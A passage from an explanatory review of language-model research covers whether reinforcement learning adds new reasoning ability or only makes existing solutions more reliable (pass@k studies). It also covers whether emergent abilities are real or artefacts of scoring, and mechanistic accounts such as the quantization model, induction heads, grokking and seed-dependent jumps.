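In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training gives models new abilities. They reasoned that if it does, a trained model should solve problems that its base model fails even with many attempts. They therefore measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts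 in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. If a base model solves each of two test problems 10% of the time, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@100 is practically 100%. If the trained model solves one problem 90% of the time and the other never, its pass@1 rises to 45% but its pass@100 falls to 50%.

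Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but adds no new ways of reasoning. Distillation, by contrast, raised a model's pass@k at every number of attempts because it brought in solutions from a stronger model. A smaller study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), partly supports their conclusion. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But longer training also modestly improved reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from learning to format answers properly.

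One objection is that pass@k rewards lucky guesses. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find it within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model they examined beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

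They also explain how a program that checks only answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, attempts with sound reasoning have a positive advantage on average. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts, and that these are right 90% of the time and the others 10%. The average advantage is then about 1.46 for sound attempts and −0.36 for the rest, so training makes sound reasoning more common. Yue and colleagues would not deny this, since the argument holds only if the model already reasons soundly in some of its attempts.

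The measurements conflict more directly. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that base models might guess correct answers, so they read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model solved 25 of the school-level problems in under 5% of its attempts, and it had at least one sound solution for 24 of them. For AIME, the count was 5 out of 6. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible. Their manual checks covered few problems, whereas Wen and colleagues covered many but used another language model to judge the reasoning, with people checking a sample of its judgements. Guessing probably explains some of the base models' lead in mathematics, but it can't explain the programming results.

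Cheng and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the test. The table gives their results for the Qwen3 model before and after training on mathematics and programming.

| Test | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@1024 before | pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 44.4% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 31.2% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 31.6% | 63.1% | 60.5% |
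| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | 3.8% | 11.2% | 34.0% | 67.0% |

The AIME figures for 1,024 attempts are shaky, since each year has only 30 problems and a single correct attempt can decide whether a problem counts as solved. BoxNet has 100 puzzles, and the increase from 34 to 67 is too large to dismiss. On CodeContests, the trained model solved 12 problems that the base model never solved but failed 22 that the base model had solved, a small net loss. On one of those 22, the base model was right in 375 of 1,024 attempts, too often for luck to explain, while all 1,024 of the trained model's programs for that problem were too slow.

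Even gains like those in BoxNet don't prove that training created something new. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 1%, the model is almost certain to solve it within that limit. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that shifting probability between strategies the model already has can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves within a given number of attempts. They also compared the strategies in 16 attempts per problem before and after training on mathematics alone. The trained model used fewer different strategies, an average of 2.66 per problem instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its attempts used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts. Some of those strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than absent, since 16 attempts can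 easily miss a rare strategy.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the base model could in principle produce any solution. The dispute over whether reasoning training adds abilities or only elicits existing ones therefore makes sense only for a stated number of attempts. If a task has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the task about 35% of the time. One can call this elicitation because the base model could already do each step, but for users the ability is new.

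For short training runs on small and medium-sized models, the evidence mostly favours Yue and colleagues' view that most of the gain is greater reliability on problems the base model could sometimes solve. The exceptions tend to come from tasks where the base model almost never succeeds. Longer training may also produce exceptions. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, in which 16,000 GPU-hours of training led a small model to solution strategies beyond those of its base model. Leading developers train far larger models with much more reinforcement learning, and none of these experiments tested that combination.

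### Why pretraining curves did not show these gains

The Qwen3 model that improved from 14.3% to 46.2% on AIME 2024 kept the same number of parameters and the same pretraining text, so the Chinchilla formula predicts the same loss before and after the improvement. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of that loss would not have predicted the gain.

Treating the extra training as more pretraining doesn't help predict its effect either. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, that much additional pretraining would lower Chinchilla's predicted loss by about 0.001. Training on checked answers has a very different effect from using the same compute to predict more text, and only experiments with such training can measure that effect.

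Forecasters could have seen from the base model's pass@k that training might improve it. A model that solves 16% of AIME problems in one attempt and 90% within 1,024 has room to improve, even after allowing for guesses. But they couldn't have predicted from that gap how much of it training would close, or when somebody would find out how to close it. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and all of them left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

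Reinforcement learning also started with so little compute that developers could increase it tenfold while adding little to the total used to train a model. That can't continue for long. If a developer starts at 3.75% of the pretraining compute, one tenfold increase raises the figure to 37.5%, and a second raises it to 375%. Once that growth slows, a trend fitted to benchmark scores from the earlier years would overestimate later scores, unless better methods made up the difference.

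## Emergent abilities, and whether their suddenness comes from the scoring

Reasoning training improves a model without making it larger, but increasing a model's size can also improve it in unexpected ways. A larger model may do well on a task where all the smaller models built and trained the same way scored no better than chance. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether such abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how tests are scored.

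### Absent in small models, present in large ones

The standard definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a chart of test score against training compute, the score stays near chance up to some point and then rises well above chance.

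GPT-3 models scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until the version with 13 billion parameters, which was trained with about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. On the exam benchmark MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives 25%, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. GPT-3 scored above chance only at 175 billion parameters and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

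When larger models show no improvement on a task, experts can misjudge what would help. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance when given one example in its prompt. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture was the cause and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

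The size at which an ability appears varies between model families. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's older LaMDA with 137 billion did not, even though the PaLM model used less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training text and changes to the model's design are likely reasons.

### Two claims, and an older meaning of the word

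*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) is the best-known reply. It points out that talk of emergence combines two claims. The first is sharpness, meaning that an ability goes from absent to present almost at once. The second is unpredictability, meaning that nobody can foresee the model size at which this happens.

Whether an ability appears suddenly is a separate question from whether it can be predicted. If a test score always began to rise sharply at the same pretraining loss, anyone able to forecast the loss could forecast the rise. A skill can also improve gradually over several generations of models and still surprise everyone because nobody had thought to test for it.

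Some researchers use "emergent" more loosely. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* lists other definitions in the literature, including any property a model has without being explicitly trained for it and any property it learned from its pretraining data. The second definition covers nearly everything a language model does.

Physicists and biologists had their own meaning for "emergence" long before the term was applied to language models. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, explain that a system has emergent properties when a new and much shorter description predicts its behaviour without tracking its parts. For example, engineers can use water's mass and pressure to calculate how it flows, without following any molecules. Emergence in this sense requires organisation at the larger scale, but the change need not be abrupt. In the clearest cases,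 the organisation arises without design or selection, as when a quartz crystal produces a voltage under pressure because of how its atoms act together.

Language models are a harder case because training adjusts every parameter towards a target, using text that already contains a great deal of human knowledge. Krakauer and colleagues therefore give little weight to a jump in a test score. A computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop, and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence in the physicist's sense. A better candidate, in their view, is a small transformer trained only on legal Othello moves, which seemed to form an internal picture of the board. That result did not involve a sudden change as models got larger. They still consider it unproven, since another study found that the picture might be a large collection of rules of thumb.

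By this standard, only evidence from inside the network can establish emergence. The dispute about sharpness and unpredictability concerns test scores and is based on Wei and colleagues' definition.

### How a smooth average can hide a jump

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that abilities can appear suddenly even while loss falls as steadily as scaling laws describe. The loss is an average over a wide variety of text, while any one task concerns only a tiny part of it. The paper compares this to the weather, where the average temperature for a season is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

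Suppose sums make up one in every 100,000 tokens of the test text. If the loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0, the model would have gone from very poor to perfect at sums, but its average loss would have fallen by only 0.00005, which is too little to show up in any fitted curve.

Ganguli's team at Anthropic gives three examples of abrupt improvement with size. GPT-3 models with under 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models scored below 30% on MMLU at sizes under 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. In a series of Google models that write programs, the share of programs that solved a given problem hardly changed over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled to 138 billion parameters.

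The argument shows that a jump is compatible with a smooth loss curve, but the team acknowledges that it doesn't explain when or why jumps happen. They add that an ability can surprise people even without a sudden jump, because a language model accepts any text as input and the ability can go unnoticed until somebody types the right request. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play, and players found that they could steer it to any other topic.

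### How exact scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which the model improves steadily at the task itself. It has four premises:

1. The loss per token on the task falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration they use a power law in the number of parameters.
2. The probability of producing the correct token is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. The test gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has n tokens, each correct with probability p and independent of the others, the model gets full marks with probability pⁿ.
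4. Researchers use a limited number of questions and a handful of model sizes. Rare successes then show up as a score of zero, and much of the rise may fall in the gap between two models.

The table shows the effect of the third premise when models improve in equal steps.

| Probability of getting each token right | Average wrong tokens out of five | Exact answers of five tokens | Exact answers of ten tokens |
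|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% | 35% |

Each step removes, on average, one wrong token from a five-token answer, but under exact scoring the first step adds 3 percentage points, the second 14 and the third 42. Longer answers make the curve look even more abrupt. The number of questions matters most for the weakest models. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model in the table would have a 78% chance of getting every five-token answer wrong. On 10,000 questions it would get about 24 right, enough to show some ability.

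GPT-3's addition scores fit this pattern reasonably well. If each answer were three independent tokens long, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-token accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. The last two models differ in size by a factor of 13, with no model in between. Per-token accuracy would have risen by about 19 points per doubling of size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, and by about 13 points per doubling after that. The underlying improvement would therefore have slowed slightly over the range where the score for exact answers jumped.

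### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

To test the explanation on arithmetic, Schaeffer's team had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With exact scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. The team then scored the same outputs by edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer, and the improvement was gradual. When the team tested many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under exact scoring. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula pⁿ predicts. Only four model sizes were available, so the team couldn't rule out a sharp change between two of them.

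They then examined BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. Of its 39 preferred scoring methods, at most 5 produced a possible emergent ability. In a list Wei compiled by hand, over 92% of the cases came from two methods: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. This share is informative because BIG-bench often applies several methods to the same task, rather than scoring nearly all tasks with only those two.

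For some of the LaMDA models' jumps on multiple-choice tasks, the team replaced the grade with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the true value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. The team also warns that about 220 tasks, 40 scoring methods and 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations, a few of which would look like jumps by chance.

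Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. Networks that recognise handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the team gave credit only for getting every character in a series right.

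The image experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a sudden jump, but not that scoring caused every jump in language models. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute, that the "mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper states more cautiously that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages and that large models may still have real ones.

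### Partial credit and practical use

An account number with one wrong digit is useless for sending money, so for a task like that, exact match measures what the user cares about. When exact-match accuracy rises from 3% to 59%, a useless tool becomes somewhat useful, and people who depend on the whole answer experience a jump even if each token improved at a steady pace. Schaeffer and colleagues explain where such a jump comes from, and they accept that the best measure depends on what people want.

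Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and found it incomplete. Many of their examples, including MMLU and Word in Context, ask the model to pick an option, so the score doesn't depend on getting every part of a long answer right. Schaeffer's team attributes the jumps on these tasks to all-or-nothing grading. If the probability of the correct option rises from 24% to 26% and passes that of the most likely wrong option, the mark for that question goes from 0 to 1.

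*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this mechanism in general terms, as a hidden score that changes gradually and crosses a threshold. But MMLU has 14,042 test questions, and if they crossed their thresholds at many different model sizes, the total score would rise slowly. It jumps only if a large share of the questions cross at about the same size, and the grading rule doesn't explain why they would.

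### Thresholds that smoother scoring did not remove

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) present the most direct experimental challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved copies about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. They plotted each score against pretraining loss instead of model size. Copies with the same loss had nearly the same score, regardless of model size.

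On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam collection and two sets of mathematical word problems), all three models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then improved. The team therefore proposes calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This avoids a problem with the older definition, which compared models by size even though small models with enough good training text can outperform much larger ones. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, for example, beat GPT-3 on MMLU.

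Du's team also scored the two exam collections with smoother metrics. The probability that the models gave the correct option stayed at chance level until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but the team argues that this early improvement did not reflect knowledge. With four options that are equally often correct, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 show knowledge, and the models reached such scores only after passing the threshold.

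Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Schaeffer's BIG-bench result. They calculate what guessing would score on the four LaMDA tasks and conclude that only the largest model did better. The smooth curve may therefore mostly reflect smaller models becoming less confident in their guesses. The calculation depends on an assumption about how the published scores average over the answer options.

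They raise a related problem with the second premise. The probability of the correct answer can rise because the model has learned what answers look like in general, which makes the wrong options more probable too. That probability can therefore rise smoothly even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

These results are better evidence for a threshold than for a sudden leap, because scores stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2 and then climbed gradually. The team did not try smoother scoring on the word problems, where answers are open-ended and exact match is most likely to distort the results. The 2.2 figure also applies only to the team's own text and vocabulary.

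### Explaining a jump and forecasting one

Showing that a known jump looks smooth under another measure is easier than predicting a jump in a model that doesn't exist yet. Schaeffer's team did make predictions before testing them, but these were about how existing models' scores would look under other measures. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six emergent BIG-bench tasks fell steadily among small models whose scores stayed near chance, but they could not tell from the loss at what size the scores would jump.

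The formula pⁿ also assumes that errors within an answer are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not really true. Suppose a model gives five-token answers with a per-token accuracy of 0.7. If its errors are independent, 17% of the answers are exactly right. If the errors cluster so that each answer is either all right or all wrong, 70% are exactly right. If every answer contains at least one error, none are. A forecaster therefore has to predict both the larger model's per-token accuracy and how its errors are distributed across answers. Researchers have since developed methods for this kind of forecast, with mixed results.

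The 2023 work still weakened the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable. Forecasting an ability requires some trace of it in smaller models. Edit distance and larger tests revealed traces of arithmetic in small GPT-3 models, so a forecaster with the right measure would at least have had data to extrapolate.

### When larger models do worse

Some scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people into common falsehoods, larger GPT-3 models repeated the falsehoods more often. A model that gets better at predicting human writing can also get better at predicting the mistakes in it. Wei and colleagues mention that larger models are also more likely to memorise passages of their training text, and that on one test of social bias, bias increased with model size when the context was ambiguous.

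In U-shaped scaling, the score falls as models grow and later recovers. TruthfulQA scores may follow this pattern, since DeepMind's Gopher scored well above chance at 280 billion parameters, but that result comes from a different model family and a multiple-choice version of the test. The effect of instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, changes direction more clearly. In one experiment, it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at around 100 billion.

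The standard definition, which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, works poorly for curves that fall as models grow. Suppose three models of increasing size score 60%, 40% and 80% on a test where chance is 50%. The definition doesn't settle whether the ability is emergent, because the largest model has it and the middle one lacks it, but the smallest has it too. The definition also leaves out abilities that disappear with size, although extrapolation fails just as badly for those. Whether a curve counts as inverse scaling also depends on how the tester defines success. If the task were to imitate common misconceptions, GPT-3's results on TruthfulQA would show steady progress.

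Exact scoring can't turn steady improvement into a U shape, because pⁿ rises whenever p does. If the score falls, p must have fallen too. In those cases the first premise fails, because the model gets worse at the particular task while its loss on general text goes down.

A mixture of rising and falling scores can also imitate an emergent ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that averaging easy and hard questions may create a threshold that neither group shows. Imagine a test that is half plain questions and half trick questions:

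| Model | Plain questions | Trick questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Third | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Largest | 95% | 45% | 70% |

The total score stays at chance for three models and then jumps, though the score on the plain questions improves by the same amount with each model. Scoring the two halves separately would show that the models were changing all along, but not when scores on the trick questions would stop falling and start rising.

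### What holds up

Nobody disputes that large models do things small ones can't do reliably. Researchers have to judge separately for each ability whether it appears suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests four checks: whether the jump remains after a change in the scoring, in the question group and in the prompt, and whether researchers can identify a new mechanism inside the model.

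Arithmetic in GPT-3 fails the first check, but MMLU passes it in Du and colleagues' models, at least as a threshold. In other cases the prompt is a likely cause, because most of the 2022 tests included worked examples in it. Krakauer and colleagues cite research suggesting that many emergent abilities come from instruction tuning combined with skill at using such examples, which improves predictably as models get larger. Jumps on twenty tasks might then reflect improvement in one general skill.

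Evidence for the fourth check comes from small or artificial systems. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, so changing the scoring cannot enable a shallower network to complete it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets this as a sign of real reorganisation. Both results count against the view that all sharpness comes from scoring, but they don't show that the famous jumps of 2022 had similar causes, and large models differ in many ways besides their number of layers.

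Part of the remaining disagreement is about how to define emergence. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail measure but grows steadily under a finer one. It can count under Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires only that smaller models lack the ability. A definition that also required a sudden jump in every measure would include far fewer cases. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested.

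The claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable has held up better than the claim that they appear suddenly, although the reason has changed. A well-chosen measure can reveal early signs of an ability on an existing test, but it can't help with a skill for which nobody has written a test. In 2022, Wei and colleagues pointed to dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models had not beaten chance, and called them prime candidates for future emergence. They could not say which of those tasks a larger model would master first, or how large it would have to be.

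## Why single skills can appear abruptly while average loss falls smoothly

Ganguli and colleagues argued that a smooth average loss can hide a sudden improvement in a single skill. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that the whole smooth curve is made up of such improvements.

### A model of separate skills

Their model makes three assumptions. First, predicting text requires many separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list, and a network either has a skill or lacks it. Second, networks learn the most frequently useful skills first. Third, the frequency with which skills are useful falls as a power law, so skill number k helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. In the simplest version, each token depends on only one skill.

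If α = 1, the frequency is proportional to 1/k². The shares must add up to 100%, so the first skill helps with 60.8% of tokens, the second with 15.2%, the tenth with 0.6% and the hundredth with 0.006%. If each token has a loss of 5 when the network lacks the necessary skill and 1 when it has it, the average loss is 1 plus 4 times the share of tokens whose skill is missing.

| Skills learned | Tokens whose skill is missing | Average loss | Further drop from the next skill |
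|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.231 | 0.0201 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 1.119 | 0.0055 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 1.060 | 0.0014 |
| 80 | 0.8% | 1.030 | 0.0004 |

When the network learns skill 41, the loss on the tokens that need it falls from 5 to 1, and the probability of the correct token rises from 0.7% to 37%. But the average loss falls by only 0.0014. Each time the number of learned skills doubles, the part of the loss above 1 roughly halves, which is a power law. For other values of α, this part shrinks approximately as n^(−α), where n is the number of skills learned.

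If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with twice the parameters can hold twice as many skills, so loss falls as a power of model size, with exponent α. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs to see a minimum number of examples of each skill in its training text to learn it. Skill 80 is a quarter as frequent as skill 40, so going from 40 to 80 skills takes four times as much text. The exponent for text is therefore smaller, α/(α+1).

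The model may also explain why scores jump on only some benchmarks. A score rises suddenly if the tasks depend on one skill, or on several with similar frequencies, and gradually if they depend on skills with very different frequencies. If researchers could measure how often a skill helps to predict the training text, they could in principle forecast when networks would learn it.

### How well the model fits

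Michaud's team first tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asked whether the number of ones at three specific positions in a string of 100 bits was odd or even, and the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. As the team increased network size or training data, the total loss fell smoothly, while each subtask went from unlearned to learned at its own point, roughly from most to least frequent. This shows that separate skills can produce a scaling law, but the team had built those skills into the data.

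Even on this task, the loss fell faster with training steps than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the exponent for network size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The Chinchilla constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues fit the model fairly well, since their size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25 and they reported 0.28. The corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues fit worse, with an implied data exponent of 0.26 and a measured one of 0.37.

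For real text, Michaud's team used Pythia, a set of language models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data. Loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. The team interprets this as a sign that most tokens draw on many skills. That interpretation makes the team's theory hard to refute, because any smooth curve can count as a sum of small steps. The team acknowledges that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops could also be due to chance, since there was only one training run per size.

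The team then tried to find the skills themselves. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they calculated how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss. They grouped tokens with similar results, assuming that the network uses the same parts to predict them. One group consisted of continuing number sequences. Group sizes fell with an exponent of −1.24, compared with −1.08 in the theoretical model, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2. The same method gave about −1.1 on the artificial task, where the true exponent was −1.4, so the rough agreement for Pythia is weak evidence.

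The model leaves out some things that probably matter. It treats skills as independent, although some may require others first. It also treats extra parameters only as extra capacity, whereas larger networks learn more from each token. To find out whether a particular jump is real, researchers have to look inside the network, which they have done in detail in a few cases.

### Induction heads

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of heads that continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursleys", split into the tokens "Durs" and "leys", and the model has just processed "Durs" for the second time. A head in an earlier layer has recorded at each position which token came before it. A head in a later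 layer, the induction head, uses this record to attend to the "leys" that followed the first "Durs", and makes "leys" more probable as the next token. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

These heads form abruptly. The team measured how much the model benefits from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. Models of very different sizes reached about the same final level, except those with a single layer, which cannot form the pair.

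Unlike most skills, copying left a visible bump in the average loss. Repetition is so common in text that copying would be one of the first skills on the list Michaud and colleagues describe.

To find the attention heads behind the jump, Olsson's team showed the models random sequences of tokens twice. They scored each head by how much, on the second showing, it attended to the token that had followed the current one on the first. Knowing facts or grammar doesn't help with random tokens, so a high score indicates copying. The scores rose in the same period of training as the benefit from earlier text, so they identify the mechanism but give little warning of the jump.

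The team also tested whether the heads were the cause. They changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, which made a single layer enough for copying. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper ones acquired it earlier. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all the benefit from earlier text. The team did not remove heads from its largest models, for which it had only about 15 saved copies per run, so the evidence there is correlational. Another change at the same time may explain part of the improvement.

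### Grokking in modular addition

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied this in a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did poorly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training set, when its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%.

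By analysing the finished network's parameters, the team worked out how it adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. For each possible answer c, it then computes a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If c is correct, every cosine is 1. If all five terms count equally, the correct answer gets a score of 5, while an answer that is off by one gets about −2. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1, which would be much harder to tell apart.

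Once the team knew the five frequencies, they could measure how far this method had developed in earlier saved copies of the network. They measured the restricted loss by removing everything except the five frequencies from the network's output. They measured the excluded loss by removing only those five frequencies and computing the loss on the training examples. The excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the new method.

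Training had three phases. For about 1,400 passes the network memorised its examples. From then until pass 9,400 the restricted loss fell and the excluded loss rose, although the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The test loss dropped only after that, as the network shed what it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking all the parameters and so favours the method that works with smaller ones. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks did not grok.

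The method had therefore been forming for thousands of passes before the jump. But the team needed the finished network to know which frequencies to measure, and they say they cannot predict when a jump will happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that researchers usually work out such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies.

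### When the outcome depends on the seed

Both of these cases concern jumps during training, whereas the emergent abilities reported in 2022 were jumps between models of different sizes, usually with one model per size. A training run also depends on its seed, the number that fixes the random starting parameters and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a jump comes from the seed.

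Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that generalised well to the longer numbers and one that did so poorly. The most common result jumped from low to high at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

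If a successful run scores 90% and a failed run scores 0%, a gradual change in the odds of success can look like a threshold.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Most common score | Average over many seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Second | 35% | 0% | 31.5% |
| Third | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Largest | 85% | 90% | 76.5% |

A team that trains one model per size has a 66% chance of seeing a single jump with no reversals. That total includes a 16% chance that the jump comes at the second size, 30% at the third and 20% at the largest. Three teams could therefore report three different thresholds, though none of those sizes is special.

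Zhao and colleagues replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the runs still fell into two clusters. Each run had either learned the method or failed to learn it, so the scoring argument of Schaeffer and colleagues can't explain these jumps.

The experiment also showed a real minimum size. One-layer networks never generalised to longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Someone who trained one model per size would probably have missed those successes and put the minimum too high.

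Repeating the full training of a large model is too expensive, so the team approximated it by taking Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replacing the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continuing training. They trained on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero because they didn't produce answers in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored around 25%, the level expected from guessing, or higher. With over 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The larger model did so consistently with 10%.

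The loss on exam questions also formed clusters, while the loss on general training text had a single peak. Seeds that hardly affect the average loss can therefore still determine whether a model acquires a particular ability. However, the clusters differed mainly in answer format, and the models recovered little of their original knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that a large model trained from scratch acquires MMLU knowledge at random.

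Random variation in whether a run succeeds may also explain some cases in which larger models do worse. In a counting task, the average score fell over part of the range of model sizes because larger networks failed more often, while the average among successful runs did not fall.

### Why the arrival is random

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied why skills can appear abruptly, using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size. In one test, models had to finish a repeated string. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at both 160 million and 410 million parameters did. The training step at which a model first gave the right answer varied with the seed, but it was earlier on average for larger models.

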